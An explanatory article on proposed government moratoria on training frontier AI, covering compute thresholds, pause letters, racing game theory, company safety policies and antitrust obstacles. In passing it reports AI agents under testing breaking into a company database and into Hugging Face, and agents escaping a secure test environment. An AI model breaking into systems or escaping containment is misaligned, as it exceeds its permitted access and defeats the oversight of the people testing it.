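# Government Moratoria on Advanced AI Development

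## What a moratorium on AI development is

A moratorium on AI development is a law that stops developers from training the most capable AI models, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Most versions would let people keep using existing models. Researchers, campaigners and lately a few legislators have proposed a moratorium because they fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control, or that help users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, before adequate safeguards exist. They want a law rather than just promises from the companies, mainly because a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a rival. As of early December 2026, no government has halted the training of the most capable models by law.

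### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best ones existing at the time. It is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (the parameters, or weights) and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. An algorithm sets these numbers, rather than engineers choosing them. Engineers start with more or less random numbers, run examples through the network, measure how far off the output is, and have the algorithm adjust each number slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

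The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributors, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it text from the internet. They then pre-train a model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, they refine the base model on chosen examples and reward it for good outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. Post-training usually takes less computation than pre-training but much more human labour. Finally, the company builds the model into a product, with a chat window, filters and web access, and releases it or keeps it for internal use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

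A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves it. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. A moratorium on development restricts training and, in its simplest form, leaves inference alone. The same experts found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each problem when they are used, and less from making models larger. So even if very large training runs were halted, users could still get better results from the models they already have.

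### FLOP and the size of a training run

"Compute" is the usual word for the processing work that AI needs, or for the chips that do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. For many language models there is a simple rule of thumb for the total. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes it as one of two common approaches that companies may use:

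C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the network takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of them, P is the number used on each token.

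Another way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In its example, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes 50% utilisation. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would need about eight weeks to do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run it had documented by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The trillion-parameter example would have been the largest known training run at the start of 2025, but only a quarter the size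 of the largest known run by mid-2026.

A company can estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run will use before it starts, which makes FLOP an appealing measure for lawmakers. Most detailed proposals for a moratorium therefore rest on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the prohibition applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the monitoring and enforcement needed for such a limit a "Compute Pause Button".

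### How a moratorium differs from a ban, a pause and a licence

A moratorium on AI development is legally binding and has a planned end, either a date or a condition. A ban is also legally binding but has no planned end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that most proposals are for moratoria because a broad restriction also gives up whatever good the forbidden models would have done, so most people who draft one envision its end. The difference can be small in practice, since a halt that lasts until somebody proves future AI safe could last forever if nobody can prove it.

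A voluntary pause is a halt that developers adopt themselves, with no legal penalty for resuming. On 30 November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intent. The Associated Press reported, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), that Amodei nonetheless called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

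The weakness of such a pause is that outsiders have to take it on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches, 2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. It concedes that the schedule probably did move, since Anthropic had already disclosed in its October share prospectus a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Written safety policies can be vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for promising to pause development "when necessary" without saying what would make a pause necessary.

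Under a licensing system, a developer may go ahead with an activity only if the government approves it first, whereas under a moratorium there is no approval to apply for until the halt ends. The two can overlap, because a regulator who refuses every licence has imposed a halt, and a moratorium with exemptions needs somebody to grant them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers both kinds of plan, from licensing above a compute threshold to strict worldwide limits on training and even a moratorium on making new AI chips. Licensing has been unpopular in Washington. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a draft presidential order of May 2026 that expressly ruled out licences and asked companies only to share models voluntarily before release. The White House still called off the signing after the industry objected.

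Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing for the gravest risks and for government power to block dangerous systems. His November essay went further, proposing that the law block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Each developer could meet that condition separately, so the law would stop some training runs, perhaps many, but would not impose a general halt.

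Finally, a government can restrict the release of models without restricting their training. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described such a scheme in 2026, in which advanced models would need clearance before public release, much as new drugs do. The US Commerce Department has used an export law to keep two models that Anthropic had already trained, Mythos and Fable, from the public for a time. Representative Ted Lieu complained about this in a statement covered by Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

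Supporters of a moratorium want to restrict training as well as release because a dangerous model can do harm before it is released. Its developer can use it internally, thieves can copy its weights, and once anyone publishes the weights nobody can recall them. In July 2026 two AI systems still under testing broke into a company's database, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues mention in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (2026). Enforcement would also be far easier if the dangerous model were never trained. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argue that once a model exists that can cause catastrophe through inference alone, governments must control inference as well as training, and controls on inference are more invasive. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that inspectors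 would have to detect forbidden uses as they ran, or verify that chips everywhere ran only approved models.

This seems right about models that are dangerous. But a rule on training applies before anyone can test the model, so it also stops models that would have turned out harmless. Scher and colleagues reply that limits should be conservative because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. But poor prediction is equally a reason to suspect that any particular limit is much too low. How much weight to give their argument depends on how bad one thinks the worst case is.

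### Two other AI moratoria

News reports use the same word for two quite different policies.

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would have halted regulation rather than development, by barring US states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected it in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That year, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI-related laws between them, according to Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation*. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order with a similar aim. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The debate over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, continues. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails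 in new essay* that Amodei thinks a federal AI law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The other is a moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of chips on which companies train and run AI. Many of its supporters worry about electricity prices, water and the local environment, and a bill in Congress would impose one nationally. Such a moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, which could slow AI development. But it would not ban training models on chips already in place. Satariano and colleagues put the number of these chips at about 20 million in August 2026.

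### From the 2023 letter to the first bills

The idea of a halt reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the companies would not act quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would oversee. The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio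 and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the open letter calling for a six-month pause lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the ethics of AI, thought the letter was sensational and distracted from harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

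The pause did not happen, and no government stepped in to impose one. A year later, the institute observed that companhad invested vast sums in infrastructure for training still larger systems. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that was already the company's plan. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Musk launched xAI within months of signing the letter, and xAI trained the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The letter's effect on politics is harder to judge. An activist movement, PauseAI, began in the Netherlands in May 2023, and governments held their first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that November, but public alarm about GPT-4 might have produced something similar without the letter.

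On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a much shorter text, this time about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Meghan, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

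One signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented the statement as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Strictly, the statement proposed a moratorium, because the prohibition would lift once two conditions were met. But it did not say who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how the public would give its support, so the prohibition could last indefinitely. The 2023 letter set its limit at an existing model, which made the limit fairly easy to identify, while the 2025 statement set it at a level of ability that no AI had yet reached and that people define differently.

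In September 2026, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Neither bill has become law.

Congress may well pass some AI legislation in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The measures it describes mostly stop well short of a halt on training. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a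 business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which is a power over release rather than training.

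## Why competing developers may not stop on their own

People who want a moratorium usually assume that AI companies will not stop by themselves, even if the people who run them are worried. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The company with the most capable model wins customers, investors and staff, so falling behind is expensive.
2. Making a model safer takes time, and halting development to do so takes more.
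3. A company that halts alone loses its position, and the public is hardly any safer, because a rival soon builds the model that the company held back.
4. Every company can work this out, so every company continues.
5. All of them may then be worse off, in their own view, than if all had stopped.
6. A rule that binds them all at once would get them out of this.

The claim that a lone halt achieves little is most convincing when rivals are close behind. A company with a two-year lead could stop for a year and still be ahead. The argument also depends on executives preferring a general halt to a general race, and some may not. A national law binds only the developers in its jurisdiction, so it can end a race between domestic companies without ending the race between countries.

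### Prisoners' dilemma or assurance game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if they both had.

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to stop training more capable models. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, influence and the chance of a catastrophe. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

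| Prisoners' dilemma | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two competing developers, A and B, each choose whether to continue or stop, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer. If B stops, A gets 8 by continuing and 6 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 3 each, although they would have gotten 6 each if both had stopped.

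Now suppose both companies think winning the race alone is dangerous, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. A company that continues while the other stops now gets a payoff of 4 instead of 8, and all other payoffs stay the same.

| Assurance game | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

A would now rather stop if B stops, but would still rather continue if B continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will too. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p to A on average, and continuing is worth 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. Stopping is therefore better when p is more than one half. In the prisoners' dilemma, continuing is worth 3 + 5p, which is 2 more than stopping whatever the value of p.

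A legal halt therefore serves a different purpose in each game. In the prisoners' dilemma, the expected penalty for continuing must exceed 2 for as long as the halt lasts. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the penalty itself must exceed 4. Each company will keep looking for ways to cheat, even when it knows that the other has stopped. In the assurance game, the law mainly has to give each company reason to believe that the other will obey. Good inspections may matter more than heavy penalties, and a private contract with a trusted inspector might work as well as a statute.

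Trust is harder to establish among more companies. Suppose there are five, and the halt fails if any one of them continues. If company A thinks each of the other four is 80% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is only 41%, so A continues.

It is hard to tell from outside which game the companies are in. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research institute wrote in June 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would say this, but so would a company in a prisoners' dilemma, since it gains whenever its rivals stop.

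### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Companies usually decide how much care to take rather than whether to stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice mathematically, with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

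A team gets 1 if its project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have chosen safety s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

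- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, while letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of se. The total gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The loss is ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

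Extra teams raise the danger here because they make each team less likely to win. A team that will probably lose anyway has little to fear from making its own AI more dangerous, but it still gains as much of an advantage as before from skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

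| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does harm because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close, because the runner-up could otherwise overtake it by being slightly more reckless. Halving enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces the 60% in the table to 20%.

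These results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because the weak teams that take risks are then unlikely to win. With the importance of skill set at μ = 10 and enmity at e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a team win, the race can also be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

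Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and suggest adding fuzzy information, unequal enmities or a race that unfolds over time. A bigger limitation for assessing a moratorium is that no team in the model can stop. Any team can also make its AI completely safe by choosing s = 1, whereas many supporters of a halt think nobody yet knows how to do this. The model therefore supports mergers, friendlier rivals and enforceable minimum standards at least as well as it supports a halt. It also doesn't show that inspections under a moratorium would be dangerous. Information does harm in the model because teams are free to act on it by cutting corners, and a binding rule would take away some of that freedom. If the halt collapsed, though, rivals who had inspected each other would resume racing with a much better idea of who was close behind.

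### Promises to pause

Several companies have promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic adopted a safety policy in 2023 under which it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes similar promises made in 2025 by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development".

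Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which one developer pausing while others carried on with weak safeguards would let the least careful companies set the pace and cost the careful one its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

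Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement of the new policy. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards that later levels might require, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to provide alone.

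Anthropic's decision to give up its promise is decent evidence for the race argument, but not a clean test of it. No rival had overtaken Anthropic during a pause, and its policy states that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would put it at a disadvantage, and because it could not measure the danger well, which would have been a problem even without competitors.

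The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also hold one back if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

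Since then, people in the industry have increasingly asked governments to step in. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of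 Google DeepMind, responded favourably the same day.

None of the four called for a moratorium that day. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address concerns about what a model might do inside the company that built it.

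Altman and Amodei took their appeal to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, and Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. Both also asked for international standards. If the companies will slow down as much as safety requires, whatever their rivals do, then the race argument is wrong about them. But Anthropic declined to promise this in its February policy, which is probably a better guide to its behavior than Amodei's statement, because its lawyers and board had to be willing to abide by it.

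### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

If the companies would all prefer a general halt, they could in principle sign a contract and hire an inspector, but in the United States this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms to competition (the "rule of reason"), but they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example of the per se kind, and Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

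Safety might not be an excuse even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this.

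The legal risk also grows with the strength of the agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but companies have little reason to trust that the others will stop. Binding commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would give them that reason, but would also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

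AI companies can be sued over a coordinated slowdown even if they have not signed an agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to the July statement, whose signatories had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, not to a company slowing down on its own. To win, they will have to show that the public posts amounted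 to an agreement. The case was still in progress in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

Amodei had anticipated the problem in the September essay, which suggested that the government mediate between the companies, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in its coverage of the suit. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026,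 *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Officials have not been keen on an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the biggest companies would use it to keep out rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects this and other reactions. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for work on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern. He alluded to 2014 guidance that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But that guidance does not clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, and a pause would require such agreements.

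In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competing AI firms need special protection if they agree to slow down for safety. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if regulators could sacrifice competition for safety, they would soon sacrifice it for whatever other social goals were popular. One thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown they had no incentive to make it safe themselves.

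A statute avoids most of the antitrust problem. Felstead observes that if the law obliged developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The plaintiffs in the California suit do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune (2026). This is a good reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, but not to prefer a halt to other laws, since a statute that set safety standards would solve the antitrust problem just as well.

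### Is the race a choice?

Some people dispute that the companies are trapped. At the Security Council meeting where Altman and Amodei also spoke, Bengio told members not to believe the companies on this point and called the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive deplored while it prepared to sell shares to the public.

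A company that profits from a race may still be unable to leave it safely, but it can also make the race faster. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry so that other companies adopt better safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the strategy also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence, and that it is not worthwhile if even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate.

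Companies have also briefly stopped on their own. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported. It announced a second pause in September, after agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to Fortune. Anthropic's six-week delay is another case. So companies can resist the pressure to continue, at least for a few weeks and after an embarrassing incident. It is much less clear whether a company could sustain a year-long pause.

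The case for regulation is much the same whether companies choose to race or are forced to. Bengio wants governments to set binding international rules because he thinks the companies are choosing to race, while the companies ask for government help because they say they have no choice. Karpf objects to the AI industry setting its own speed. If the companies are freer than they claim, they deserve more of the blame, and ordinary incentives such as fines might be enough to slow them down, but a legislature could still reasonably decide to stop them.

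The government may want the race, which is a more awkward problem for supporters of a moratorium. The day before the Security Council met, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China in AI and would stay there. He refused to hold back a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution did, The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump had answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way gives its companies another reason to hurry, and Anthropic cited the political climate when it withdrew its promise to pause. Companies in a race might need an outside authority to stop them all at once, but that authority may not want to.

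## Which training the law would forbid

A law against training dangerous models has to specify which training runs are illegal. Hardly anyone wants to forbid all machine learning, since hospitals, banks and universities train small models all the time. But nobody can measure danger directly, so drafters have to use something that tends to go with it: the computation a run takes, what the model can do, the kind of work the developer is doing, or the size of the company. Ideally, developers could check whether a run was legal before starting it and could not easily evade the rule, but none of these options quite achieves both.

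### Training compute

A run's FLOP total is known in advance, and a regulator can check it against the company's chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for using compute rather than tests of dangerous capabilities because tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

The usual training compute threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than that. It does not prohibit training such models, but it imposes duties such as publishing a safety plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a threshold a hundred times lower. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring,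 and smaller runs would need neither.

By the 6 × P × D rule, a model with 8 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the prohibition threshold of 10^24. A thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach that threshold in about 23 days. The prohibition would therefore affect many more organisations than the few at the frontier. It would even forbid developers to repeat the training runs of models already in use, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

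A prohibition on training above 10^26 FLOP would have let Anthropic release most of its 2026 Claude models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he thinks a threshold of 10^26 misses some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the totals include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. A reply there points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26.

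### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls r-fold each year, then after t years it is

C = C₀ / r^t

For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, this gives:

| Fall per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
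| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

*The Closing Window* reports published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A fixed compute threshold might therefore work for several years or be nearly useless after one. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, nearly two years' progress at the slowest of these rates.

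Some evidence suggests that better methods now matter more than bigger training runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. AP reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

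A moratorium that lasts for years therefore needs a threshold that somebody can lower quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it. That might be sensible in a bill meant to spare ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, but it would be a serious mistake in a moratorium. European Union law lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

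*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using broad capability tests to set the new compute threshold. If a developer matched the best existing scores with a fifth of the compute, for example, the regulator could lower the threshold fivefold. However, the regulator would learn that the threshold was too high only after somebody had trained the more efficient model. The proposal includes a large safety margin, mainly because the tests are imprecise, and the margin would also help with this delay.

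### What counts as one training run

A threshold also needs a rule for adding up compute, or a company could divide one large run into several legal stages. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

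The rule is hard to apply when someone other than the original developer does the fine-tuning. Suppose a student downloads a published model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it on one computer. If the original training counts towards the student's total, the student has broken the law with a few dollars' worth of computing. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the limit by passing a half-trained model to a cooperating firm to finish. The bill counts changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model, but does not specify whether a second developer's total includes the first's. A moratorium could exempt small modifications, but a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, for instance by removing its safeguards.

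Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, raises a similar problem. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less compute, and the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation is probably better at spreading existing abilities than at producing new ones, so it matters most if existing models are already dangerous.

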